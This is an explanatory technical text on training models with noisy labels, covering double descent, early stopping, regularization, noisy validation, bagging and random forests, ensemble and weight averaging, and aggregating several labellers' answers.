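Nikolaou measured how excess risk changed with model size for a classifier built on random features, using 512 examples and 20% label noise. The excess risk was 0.034 with 64 features, 0.33 with 528, and 0.099 with 4,096. V followed the same pattern, rising from 0.26 bits to 0.98 and then falling to 0.57. Even after this second descent, the largest model's excess risk was about three times that of the 64-feature model. A small ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, removed the peak.

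Averaging also removes much of the peak, which is further evidence that variance causes it. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Single networks showed the peak near the smallest width that could fit all the labels. Averaging the predicted probabilities of eight sampled chains of networks reduced the peak in classification error and eliminated it in cross-entropy.

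Curth and colleagues dispute that the number of parameters is the right quantity to plot. They re-examined well-known double descent experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that the way of adding parameters changed partway along each curve. The original tree experiment grew a single tree until it fitted the data, then averaged more and more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from growing to averaging at a different point. In linear regression, the switch happens automatically when p reaches n. After that, the number of fitted dimensions stays at n, and extra features only improve those dimensions.

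They then replaced the raw count with the effective number of parameters, computed from the squared weights at new inputs. This number stopped rising at the switch, and plotting the error against it gave an ordinary U-shaped curve. In the models they analyzed, which do not include deep networks, a large parameter count is no evidence that much noise reaches the predictions, and the weights at new inputs are a better guide.

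## Deciding when to stop training and how strongly to regularize

A network that eventually fits every wrong label may predict well partway through training, when it has learned the underlying pattern but not yet the errors. Early stopping means using the model as it was at that point. Regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, makes the training labels harder to fit. Whether either helps depends on what the model learns last and whether that changes its predictions for new inputs.

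### Why shared patterns come first

Suppose a linear model for the sine example has the sine wave as a feature shared by all 100 training examples, plus one private feature per example that is nonzero only at that example's input. In each step of gradient descent, contributions from all 100 examples add up in the shared weight's update, while only one example contributes to each private weight's update. The model therefore learns the wave about 100 times as fast as it learns the error in any single label.

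For linear and kernel models with squared loss, one can split the n training labels into n independent patterns, called directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue s, which measures how strongly the model responds to it. The unfitted part of a direction shrinks at the rate s, so after a training time t the model has fitted the share

1 − exp(−t·s)

The table uses s = 1 for the wave and s = 0.01 for the other 99 directions, which contain only noise.

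| Training time t | Share of wave fitted | Share of other directions fitted | Clean error, training inputs | Clean error, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 0.0021 | 0.0026 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.037 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.089 | 0.0009 |

At the training inputs, the clean error is lowest near t = 4.6 and then rises toward the noise variance of 0.09. At new inputs it never rises, because the private features are zero there. If the weak directions were waves with more cycles, the errors would spread to points between the training inputs, and the error in the last column would rise too.

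Early stopping also discards any part of the target that lies in a weak direction. A real ripple with s = 0.01 would be only 5% fitted at t = 5. Stopping early doesn't help against errors that many examples share. When diabetes is over-recorded in heavy patients, the error forms a strong direction, so a model learns it early, along with the true pattern.

### The case for stopping early

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that image networks can fit random labels perfectly, without any change to their training settings. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that networks nevertheless tend to learn simple patterns first. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proved that, for one family of datasets, gradient descent fits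 only the correct labels in the first few steps, and the weights must move far from their starting values before the network begins to fit the wrong ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) therefore calls early stopping crucial when labels are noisy.

Two later analyses follow shallow networks to the end of training. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025), each input consists of a signal that depends on the true class and a random background that does not. A two-layer network first learns the signal, and at that stage it predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Later it uses the backgrounds to fit many of the wrong labels.

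Han and colleagues prove that the final error on new data is then at least half the smaller of the two flip rates, so at least 10% if both are 20%. The result relies on an unusual test set, in which every new example reuses the background of some training example with fresh noise added. A background that the network has tied to a wrong label can therefore reappear and cause an error. The error could be much smaller with entirely new backgrounds.

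Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied networks trained on numerical labels that depend on one hidden direction of the input, plus Gaussian noise. The network learns this direction early, while its training and test errors are still almost equal. Much later, after a time proportional to the number of hidden units, it starts fitting the noise. The test error then rises until the network predicts no better than a kernel method whose features were never adapted to the data. Montanari and Urbani call this decline "feature unlearning". Wider networks reach it later, so a training run of fixed length may end before the test error rises.

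### Cats, dogs and automobiles

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) tested whether large networks also get worse late in training. The training set was 7,000 photographs from CIFAR-10: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles each given a fixed random label, "cat" or "dog". No pattern predicts the automobile labels, so a network can fit them only by memorizing each one. The share of automobiles whose assigned labels it still fails to predict shows how far memorization has gone. Clean error is the error on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

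The models were a network with frozen random features, convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and deeper residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 adjustable parameters per training image. The trainable networks made 1,500 passes through the data, with squared loss and no weight penalty. Most results are averages over about 30 runs.

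In frozen-feature models and smaller or shallower networks, error on cats and dogs fell, then rose as the models fitted the automobiles, which is the pattern behind the textbook advice. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest error only after they had classified every automobile according to its random label, and that error hardly rose afterwards. Their training loss was still above zero and slowly falling, so they had not quite interpolated.

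The result held with cross-entropy and randomly cropped and mirrored images, with runs of up to 2,000 passes, and with different batch sizes and training-set sizes. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the optimizer, the large deep networks still lost less than the others.

A network can easily memorize random labels on images of automobiles, since it can tell them apart from cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with the random labels on cats and dogs. With cross-entropy, all the networks stayed close to their best error. With squared loss, the deeper networks at the two larger sizes again did best after fitting every random label, but some then got visibly worse.

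In this version, 20% of the labels were random, but about half of those were correct by chance, so only about 10% were wrong. In the experiments with up to 80% random labels, only automobiles had random labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová have therefore not shown that large networks don't need early stopping when many labels are wrong within the classes they must predict.

Other experiments suggest that they can't. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits with symmetric label noise. Networks trained with cross-entropy reached 88% accuracy with early stopping and 34% without it. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 83% and 50%. In the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues described earlier, early stopping also raised the accuracy of forward correction under 80% noise.

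### Three kinds of kernel

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied when late training does no harm by exactly solving a simpler case, a kernel model. Such a model predicts from a new input's similarities to the training inputs, as measured by a function called a kernel. In their data, a share 1 − ε of the labels follows a linear rule, and the rest are assigned by coin toss.

When the inputs have many dimensions, the kernel splits into two parts. A linear part learns the rule, and a private part responds only when an input is compared with itself, like the private features in the sine example. Let b be the strength of the private part relative to the linear one. After the model has fitted every label, each direction of the linear part contributes to new predictions in the proportion

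s / (s + b)

where s is now the direction's eigenvalue in the linear part alone. A linear model with a ridge penalty of strength b, which adds b times the sum of squared weights to the squared loss, gives exactly the same proportion. The private part therefore acts as a built-in penalty. It absorbs whatever the penalized linear fit leaves over at the training inputs and contributes nothing elsewhere.

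The best strength depends only on the share of random labels:

b* = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This is 0.94 for 10% random labels, 1.45 for 20% and 5.28 for 50%. Even without random labels it is 0.57, because a linear function cannot match labels of exactly +1 and −1, and the mismatch acts like noise. There are three cases:

- If b is below b*, the kernel is rule-dominated. The built-in penalty is too weak, so the error eventually rises and early stopping helps.
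- If b is above b*, the kernel is fact-dominated. The error falls until the model has fitted every label, but the penalty is too strong and the final error is higher than it could be.
- If b equals b*, the fully trained model has a lower error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

The boundary beyond which early stopping helps does not depend on the number of examples or the size of the starting weights. Past it, the benefit can still be small. For a kernel with b = 1.89, early stopping starts to help once more than 26% of labels are random, and the gains marked on Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's chart range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

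The theory shows that fitting random labels can be harmless, but it does not explain why large networks behave this way. A kernel stays fixed, whereas a network builds its own features during training, and nobody has shown that these features have a strength near b*. They would not need that strength to produce this behavior, since any fact-dominated kernel also improves until the end of training. In a test on the cat, dog and automobile images, some kernels barely got worse late in training, but their final errors differed considerably, so a flat error curve does not prove that a model is good. The boundary could also move if the rule depended mainly on a few strong directions of the input, as it may in photographs.

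### Weight penalties

With a ridge penalty of strength λ, the model fits a share s/(s + λ) of each direction, no matter how long training lasts. Early stopping separates strong directions from weak ones more sharply. In the sine example with waves as the weak directions, the best penalty is about λ = 0.06, at which the model fits 94% of the true wave and 14% of each noise direction. The clean error is then 0.0042, nearly four times the 0.0011 from early stopping.

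In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's model, ridge instead does better than early stopping. For a rule-dominated kernel, a ridge penalty that raises the total strength from b to b* gives the lowest possible error, which no stopping time quite matches. The rule is spread evenly over all directions of the input, including weak ones, so the sharp cutoff from early stopping discards too much of it. In the same calculation, stopping early no longer helps once the built-in and added penalties together reach b*.

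The formula for b* also implies that noisier labels require a stronger penalty. But the right strength for a real network depends on features that nobody knows in advance, so people try several values and compare the results on held-out data.

Networks normally avoid overfitting for reasons other than explicit regularization. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts that random-label experiments in 2016 found such regularization neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. It can still help when labels are noisy. Arpit and colleagues found that well-tuned regularization, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), made it harder for networks to fit noise without harming their performance on real data.

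### Augmentation and deliberate label noise

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of each example, such as cropped or mirrored photographs, usually with the label unchanged. A network takes longer to fit a mislabeled image this way, because it has to learn the wrong label for many versions of the image instead of one. If it succeeds, it may give the wrong label to a wider range of similar images. Augmentation could therefore help early in training and do harm later.

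*Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) summarizes experiments that Pereira and colleagues published in 2022. Augmentation greatly improved results under symmetric and asymmetric noise, even when 80% of labels were wrong. Under semantic noise, where the errors depend on what the image shows, it helped little and sometimes hurt. This fits the account above, since altered copies of an image keep the features that led to the wrong label. The best kind of augmentation varied between datasets.

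Zheng and Teng find the success at 80% noise surprising because learning usually requires a noise rate below one half, but the limit for symmetric noise is higher when there are more than two classes. They also argue that augmentation makes learning less stable because it loosens their upper bounds on the error. A looser bound does not mean a larger error, and they warn that their proofs may contain minor mistakes.

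Augmentation doesn't necessarily prevent memorization. In the experiments with cropped and mirrored images, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's networks still learned every random label.

Another remedy is to add label noise on purpose. In label-noise gradient descent, each training step starts from the recorded labels and flips each one with a small probability p. Without the flips, the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) would keep falling as the model grew more confident, so training would keep changing the weights. The flips make the average loss lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1 − p. At p = 0.1, an example that has reached 90% confidence no longer changes the weights on average. This limits how much the model can rely on the peculiarities of single examples.

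Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* that randomly flipping labels during training can help a two-layer network generalize when the signal is weak compared with the random background. In this setting, ordinary gradient descent drives the training loss toward zero but leaves an error of at least 24% on new data. With random flips, the training loss stays well above zero, but the error on new data becomes very small if the input has enough dimensions. Reaching that low error takes more steps than ordinary training needs to fit its labels. In tests on CIFAR-10 images with noise added to their fine detail, the method outperformed ordinary training by a margin that grew with the added noise.

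In this theorem, the recorded labels are all correct, and the network would otherwise memorize the background. If some labels are already wrong, the added flips increase the error rate. With a noise rate of 20% and p = 0.1, the label used at any step is wrong 26% of the time, and the gap between the frequencies of right and wrong labels narrows from 60 to 48 percentage points. The method might still help by limiting memorization, but the proof does not cover that case.

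### Choosing a stopping point with noisy validation labels

Practitioners usually choose a stopping point by checking the error on a held-out validation set after each pass through the data. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) uses a small validation set with clean labels or, if none is available, a known noise rate. The noise rate helps because a perfect model's predictions would differ from exactly that share of the training labels, so a training error below the noise rate means the model has begun to fit incorrect labels.

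Often only noisy labels are available for validation. If the noise is symmetric and the true class is still the most common label, the error on noisy labels is a fixed increasing function of the clean error, as shown earlier for two classes. With a large enough validation set, noisy labels then give the same stopping point as clean ones. Toner and Storkey prove that symmetric noise with the same rate at every input is the only kind for which this holds for all data and candidate models.

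A two-class example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the classes are equally common, every 0 is labelled correctly, and 40% of the 1s are labelled 0. Misclassifying a true 0 always counts as an error on the noisy labels. Misclassifying a true 1 counts as an error 60% of the time, but classifying it correctly counts as one 40% of the time. On average, misclassifying a true 1 therefore adds only a fifth as much to the measured error as misclassifying a true 0.

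| Model | Error on class 0 | Error on class 1 | Clean error | Error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| Later in training | 2% | 40% | 21% | 25% |

The later model scores better on the noisy validation set, although its clean error is twice the earlier model's. Backward correction of the validation score removes this distortion if the flip rates are known.

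A perfect model would still score best here, with an error of 20% on the noisy labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any class-conditional noise under which each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other. It also shows that a model's error on clean labels is at most its shortfall from the best possible noisy score, divided by the smallest gap between the frequency of a right label and that of a wrong one. In the example, the gap is 0.2, so the bounds are 30% for the earlier model and 25% for the later one. Both bounds hold, but they rank the two models in the wrong order. The guarantee is useful for models that are close to perfect, but much less useful for choosing between mediocre ones.

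Noisy validation worked better for networks in practice than this theory suggests. Toner and Storkey compared it with clean validation on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions. In 93% of the combinations, noisy validation did as well as clean validation or better, allowing for variation between runs. In their counterexample, they trained a decision tree on data in which 42% of labels had moved to one particular wrong class. The depth that scored best on noisy labels had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. For a neural network on the same data, the noisy and clean scores peaked at almost the same time. This may be because a network's errors on different classes rise and fall together during training, but Toner and Storkey say their theory does not explain the result.

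The agreement ended abruptly once the true class was no longer the most common label, which happened at a noise rate of 33% for asymmetric noise on handwritten digits and 90% for symmetric noise on clothing images. Systematic errors can make a wrong label the most common one in part of the data while the overall noise rate stays low. If a validation set over-records diabetes in heavy patients, a model that makes the same error will score better on it, and no stopping rule based on that set will reveal the problem. A shared offset in numerical labels has the same effect. In these cases, only carefully relabelled validation examples help.

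The size of the validation set matters too. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with 99% probability, a model's accuracy measured on 1,000 noisy examples will exceed its true accuracy on noisy labels by at most 4.8 percentage points. That margin is too wide for choosing between neighbouring stopping points, but comparing models on the same examples is more precise. If two models disagree on 50 of the 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With two classes and 20% symmetric noise, a 2-point difference in accuracy on clean labels would shrink to 1.2 points on noisy ones, which is larger than the standard error but far from conclusive. In such a comparison, one clean label provides about as much information as 2.8 noisy ones.

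Some methods avoid a validation set, which leaves more examples for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) tracks how much the predictions on the training set change during training, and stops at the first low point. The idea is that predictions settle once the network has learned the correct labels and start changing again when it starts fitting the wrong ones. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, found that while a network fits wrong labels, the gradients of individual examples point in a wider variety of directions, and that the variety shrinks again afterwards. They saw this with human labelling mistakes as well as artificial ones. In several settings the widening began before the test error rose, but they identified its starting point only in hindsight.

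A signal for when to stop training can mislead when the noise has a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested a measure that peaks when predictions are neither uniform nor certain. On handwritten digits, stopping at the peak worked about as well as established rules with up to 40% of labels randomly wrong, but much worse at 60% and above. When each wrong label was the next class in order, the peak came within the first two passes through the data, far too soon to be useful.

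Early stopping can also end training too soon when it relies on a validation set. Toner and Storkey stopped training after ten passes without improvement. On one dataset with asymmetric noise, all six loss functions did better when training ran to the end, by up to ten percentage points, and using clean validation labels did not eliminate the difference. The rule must have stopped training before a later improvement. Running the full schedule and keeping the model with the best validation score avoids this problem and also suits large networks that do best at the end, but it uses the computing time that early stopping would have saved.

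## Averaging over models and over repeated labels

Early stopping and regularization limit how much noise a single model fits. Aggregation combines many models, or many labels for the same example, so that their errors partly cancel. The errors cancel more when they are more independent.

### The variance of an average

Suppose B models predict the same quantity. Each prediction has variance v, and any two have correlation c, so their covariance is cv. The variance of the average is the sum of B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, divided by B²:

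variance of the average = (Bv + B(B − 1)cv) / B² = cv + (1 − c)v/B

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With c = 0.5, the average of ten models has 55% of the variance of a single model, and the average of a thousand still has 50%. With c = 0.1, the figures are 19% and 10%.

Models trained on the same labels are correlated because the same label errors affect them all. Averaging an unlimited number of models would remove the effect of random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights, but the result would still depend on the labels. If one label is too high by 1 and the models give it an average weight of 0.2, the average prediction is too high by 0.2, however many models there are. The term cv is the combined variance from all such errors.

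In *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, O'Connell (2026) proves that this floor is above zero for a forest of decision trees if at least one noisy label has some chance of influencing the prediction. In a simulation with 400 examples, O'Connell kept the inputs fixed and drew 300 new sets of labels. As the number of trees grew, the variance of the forest's predictions levelled off within 1.3% of a separate estimate of the floor.

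Two models trained on the same labels differ by a mean square of 2(1 − c)v, which depends only on the part that averaging can remove, so disagreement among the models can't be used to estimate the floor. Models may agree closely because little noise reached them or because they all absorbed the same noise.

### Bagging the nearest-neighbour rule

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each model on a random resample of the training set. Each resample usually consists of n draws with replacement from the n examples, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

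The one-nearest-neighbour rule shows exactly what this does to noise. The rule copies the label of the closest training example, so its noise variance is σ². After bagging, a model copies the i-th nearest label if its resample contains that example but none of the nearer ones. Biau, Cérou and Guyader (2010), in *On the Rate of Convergence of the Bagged Nearest Neighbor Estimate*, give the probability for m draws:

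wᵢ = (1 − (i − 1)/n)ᵐ − (1 − i/n)ᵐ

The first term is the chance that every draw misses the i − 1 nearest examples, and the second is the chance that every draw misses the i nearest. These probabilities are also the labels' weights in the average of a very large number of models.

For full-size resamples of a large dataset, the weights are about 0.63, 0.23, 0.09 and 0.03, each 37% of the one before. Their squares add up to 0.46, so the noise variance falls from σ² to 0.46σ². Adding more models or more data cannot lower it further.

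The correlation formula gives the same answer. Each model copies a single label, so v = σ². Two models share noise only if they copy the same label, which happens with probability c = w₁² + w₂² + … = 0.46. The average of ten models therefore has a noise variance of 0.52σ², and the average of a hundred has 0.47σ².

Smaller resamples lower the floor because two models are less likely to be trained on the same nearby example. With resamples a tenth the size of the dataset, the nearest label gets a weight of about 0.1, and the noise variance falls to about 0.05σ². The table applies this to the sine example, where σ² is 0.09.

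| Method | Noise variance | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | 1.00σ² | 0.090 |
| Bagged, full-size resamples | 0.46σ² | 0.042 |
| Bagged, resamples of one tenth | 0.05σ² | 0.007 |
| Plain average of 18 neighbours | 0.06σ² | 0.0065 |

Bagging with small resamples is thus another way of averaging neighbours. Samworth (2012), in *Optimal weighted nearest neighbour classifiers*, compared it with k-nearest neighbours for classification with large datasets, tuning each method to its best setting. Bagging's excess error was about 18% higher with one input dimension, equal with two, and lower with three or more. As the dataset grows, the best resample size becomes a smaller fraction of it. Biau and colleagues note that much of the evidence against bagging nearest neighbours came from full-size resamples.

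Voting can remove the entire benefit of bagging nearest-neighbour classifiers. The training example nearest to the query appears in about 63% of full-size resamples, so its label wins the vote when there are many models. Samworth points out that the bagged classifier then does no better than a single nearest-neighbour classifier. Averaging numerical predictions or probabilities avoids this because the models trained on the other 37% of resamples still affect the result.

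### Why forests of fully grown trees tolerate wrong labels

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes by a series of yes-or-no questions. In a fully grown tree, each box may contain only one training example, and the tree copies that example's label. A random forest bags such trees and restricts each split to a random selection of features. Biau and Devroye (2010) describe the forest's prediction as a weighted average over neighbouring examples, so the calculation for bagged nearest neighbours also applies to forests, with different weights.

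A wrong label affects a tree only inside the box that contains the mislabeled example. The boxes differ from tree to tree, so a nearby input may share that example's box in a few trees but not in the rest. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) contrasts this with a model too rigid to fit a wrong label locally, where one such label can shift the whole decision boundary.

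The forest usually still gives the wrong answer at the mislabelled example itself, because about 63% of the trees have that example in their resample and return its recorded label. This explains how the random forest in Nikolaou's comparison could fit almost every training label and still predict new examples well. With numerical labels, the other trees pull the average away from the recorded value. *When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) cites earlier work for this point, that standard forests do not interpolate because they sample the data.

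Selecting features at random lowers the correlation between trees, but it also affects the variance of each tree. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (2013) shows both effects in a test with between one and eight features available at each split. With many features available, the trees made similar splits and remained correlated. With very few, individual trees varied so much that the forest became less stable. The forest's variance was low when four features were available.

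Revelas and colleagues found in simulations that restricting the features nearly always reduced the forest's variance and increased its bias. When the labels were noisy, variance was the larger part of the error, so forests did better than plain bagging. They also tended to do better when the features were correlated. Plain bagging did better when many features were irrelevant, because a random selection then often left out the useful ones.

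If two trees share no training examples and the label errors are independent, the noise in their predictions is independent too. O'Connell argues that such trees remain correlated because the same underlying pattern leads them to similar splits, but they share only the signal or a bias, and neither is part of the noise variance. Similar splits do matter when trees share examples, because they make the trees more likely to average the same labels.

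Averaging trees does not make every random forest robust to noise. *Analysis of a Random Forests Model* gives a variance bound for a simplified forest. When the trees are fully grown, this bound shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

That 2010 paper attributes even this slow decline to averaging, since a single tree with about one example per box overfits badly. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest was the most accurate of the classic models on clean labels, but its accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of labels were flipped. A support vector machine was more robust. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would also decline linearly, so the trees may have relied on the same few labels.

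### Bagging under injected noise

In *Experiments on Ensembles with Missing and Noisy Data* (2004), Melville, Shah and colleagues compared ensembles of 15 trees with single trees on 11 datasets of 57 to 699 examples. They deleted feature values, replaced feature values with random ones, or changed class labels, at levels from 0% to 40%. They changed labels only in the training data, but altered feature values in both the training and test data.

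Besides bagging, they tested Decorate, which deliberately makes the trees differ by training each new tree on the real data plus artificial examples labeled to contradict the current ensemble. The table gives the geometric mean, across datasets, of each method's error divided by a single tree's error. The bagging figures for missing values are derived from the published comparisons of Decorate with bagging and with single trees.

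| Noise level | Missing values: bagging | Missing values: Decorate | Wrong labels: bagging | Wrong labels: Decorate | Noisy features: bagging | Noisy features: Decorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
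| 40% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Bagging reduced the error by 9% to 16% throughout. When some labels were wrong, it was significantly better than a single tree on 7 to 9 of the 11 datasets and significantly worse on at most one. Boosted trees had a higher average error than single trees when label noise was 10% or more.

The label-noise levels are higher than the actual share of wrong labels. Melville and colleagues sampled with replacement when choosing which examples to corrupt, so some were chosen more than once. At the 40% level, only about 33% of the examples were chosen at all.

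Decorate had its clearest advantage with missing values, possibly because its artificial examples had no missing values. With noisy features, every ensemble lost accuracy at about the same rate as the single tree. The ensembles reduced variance but did not undo the damage to the inputs.

Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Boosting and Noise*, ran a similar test with neural networks on four datasets containing 5% to 30% noise. Bagging's advantage over a single network generally grew with the noise, as did that of simple ensembles, whose networks train on the same data but start from different weights.

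They also built artificial data in which a flat boundary separated two classes and 20% of the examples were mislabelled, all on the same side. Bagging's error did not rise as the ensemble grew. This is a modest success, because one-sided errors can shift the boundary for every network in the ensemble.

*Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) added Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.52 to numerical training labels. An ensemble of networks generally had lower variance than a single network.

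### Networks that share all their training data

Bagging lowers the correlation between models by giving them different data. Ensembles of large networks usually train on the same data, which leaves only the random choices in training to average over. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analyse this case for models built on random features. The error of an average of B models is

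shared part + (error of one model − shared part) / B

The shared part is the average product of two models' errors at the same input. It equals the bias plus cv, so this is the variance formula with the bias added.

Yang and colleagues draw the error in each label once and train every model on those same errors in every pass through the data. Label noise therefore contributes to the shared part as well as to the differences between models. Their detailed results on when to stop training assume correct labels. With as many parameters as examples, where the double descent peak occurs, a single model's error eventually grows with the square root of training time. The shared part stays bounded, so averaging suppresses the growth and makes longer training worthwhile.

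The same pattern appeared in small language models trained repeatedly on a fixed collection of web text. The removable part of the loss fell roughly as 1/B. Averaging four models of 85 million parameters each gave a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than that of one model twice as wide, for the same estimated training compute. According to the fitted trend, the best stopping point for four models is about 45% later than for one. Nobody added errors to this text, so the experiment shows that averaging reduces variance but doesn't measure how much label noise remains.

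### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Running an ensemble of B networks takes B times as much computation as running one. Averaging the networks' weights avoids this by producing a single network. For linear models, averaging the weights gives the same predictions as averaging the outputs. For deeper networks, weight averaging generally works only if all the networks started from the same pretrained network, because separately trained networks can arrange the same features in different ways.

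*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) applied weight averaging to reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers from pairs in which a labeller preferred one answer. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected summary in 25% of the training pairs. A model made by averaging the weights of two reward models reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the average of the two models' predictions did. It was also more accurate on summaries from new sources, by at most about two percentage points.

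A simplified network suggests why averaging weights can reduce memorization of wrong labels more than averaging predictions does. Suppose a feature affects the output only if one layer detects it and the next layer uses it, and each training run learns both parts with probability p. Averaging the predictions of many runs gives the feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights gives each layer a strength of p, and the layers multiply, so the feature's strength is p². With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn has a strength of 0.81, while one that 10% learn has a strength of 0.01. If each run memorizes wrong labels through different features, weight averaging removes much of that memorization.

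The argument fails for errors that every run learns in the same way. Ramé and colleagues note that tired or confused labellers may favour long or polite answers. If they do so consistently, p is close to 1 and the preference for such answers remains after averaging.

Ramé and colleagues also used the reward models trained on swapped labels to choose the best of many candidate summaries. Weight averaging again did better than averaging predictions, and six models did better than two. However, the same large language model supplied the original preferences and judged many of the results, so the test can show resistance to the random swaps but cannot reveal mistakes in that model's own preferences.

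### Several labels for one example

Repeated labels reduce the noise before training begins. For numerical labels with independent errors, the mean of r labels has noise variance σ²/r. For classes, the usual method is a majority vote. If five labellers each err 30% of the time, independently, the vote is wrong when at least three of them err:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The noise rate falls from 30% to 16%. If each labeller were wrong more than half the time, voting would raise it.

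Labellers often find the same examples difficult. Suppose each labeller is wrong 70% of the time on a hard fifth of the examples and 20% of the time on the rest. Each labeller then has an overall error rate of 30%, and the correlation between two labellers' errors is only 0.19.

| Labels per example | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, some examples hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
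| 3 | 22% | 24% |
| 5 | 16% | 21% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |

Adding more labellers never brings the errors in the second column much below 20%, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard examples. A majority vote of five labellers raises the error rate on those examples from 70% to 84%. Hard examples account for about half of the errors before voting and 78% afterwards. Voting removes mostly random errors, and the errors that remain follow a pattern that a model can learn.

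Agreement between labellers can be used to estimate their accuracy only if their errors are independent. When a question has two possible answers, two labellers who each err at rate e agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% among the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, which corresponds to an error rate of about 16% each. If the labellers shared some mistakes, the true error rate was higher, and if some questions had no right answer, the calculation doesn't apply.

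### Estimating each labeller's accuracy

A simple majority ignores differences in skill. Suppose one expert errs 10% of the time and two novices each err 30% of the time. Their majority vote is wrong 13% of the time, so the expert does better alone.

When labellers' errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, and the classes are equally common, the most accurate vote weights each labeller by log((1 − e)/e), where e is the labeller's error rate. An expert with a 10% error rate gets a weight of 2.20 and a novice with a 30% error rate gets 0.85, so the expert outvotes two novices but not three.

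The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate error rates without knowing the true labels. Their method gives each labeller a table of probabilities, much like the transition matrix T, for recording each class when another is true. It then works as follows:

1. Use the votes to make a first guess at the probability of each class for every example.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with these probabilities to estimate the labeller's table and how common each class is.
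3. Recalculate the class probabilities, giving more influence to labellers whose tables show fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The pattern of agreement makes this possible. If labellers i and j have error rates eᵢ and eⱼ, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ)

Three labellers give three such equations for three unknown error rates. In the example, the expert agrees with each novice 66% of the time, and the novices agree with each other 58% of the time. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. For the expert, (1 − 2e)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so e = 0.1. Two labellers give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method then needs a further assumption.

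Now suppose the novices each still have an error rate of 30%, but often make the same mistakes and so agree 90% of the time. The same equations then give estimated error rates of 32% for the expert and 5% for each novice, so the weighted vote would follow the novices. A few examples with carefully checked labels would reveal the problem, so they are useful even when every example has several labels.

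### More labels or more examples

With a fixed labelling budget, one can label many examples once or fewer examples several times. Single labels are usually better if unlabelled examples are free and the learning algorithm averages well. In least squares, label noise adds variance to the predictions at the training inputs in proportion to σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance of a label and n is the number of examples. Averaging r labels per example, with the same total number of labels, divides both σ² and n by r, so this variance stays the same. But single labels cover more inputs, which reduces the other errors that come from limited data.

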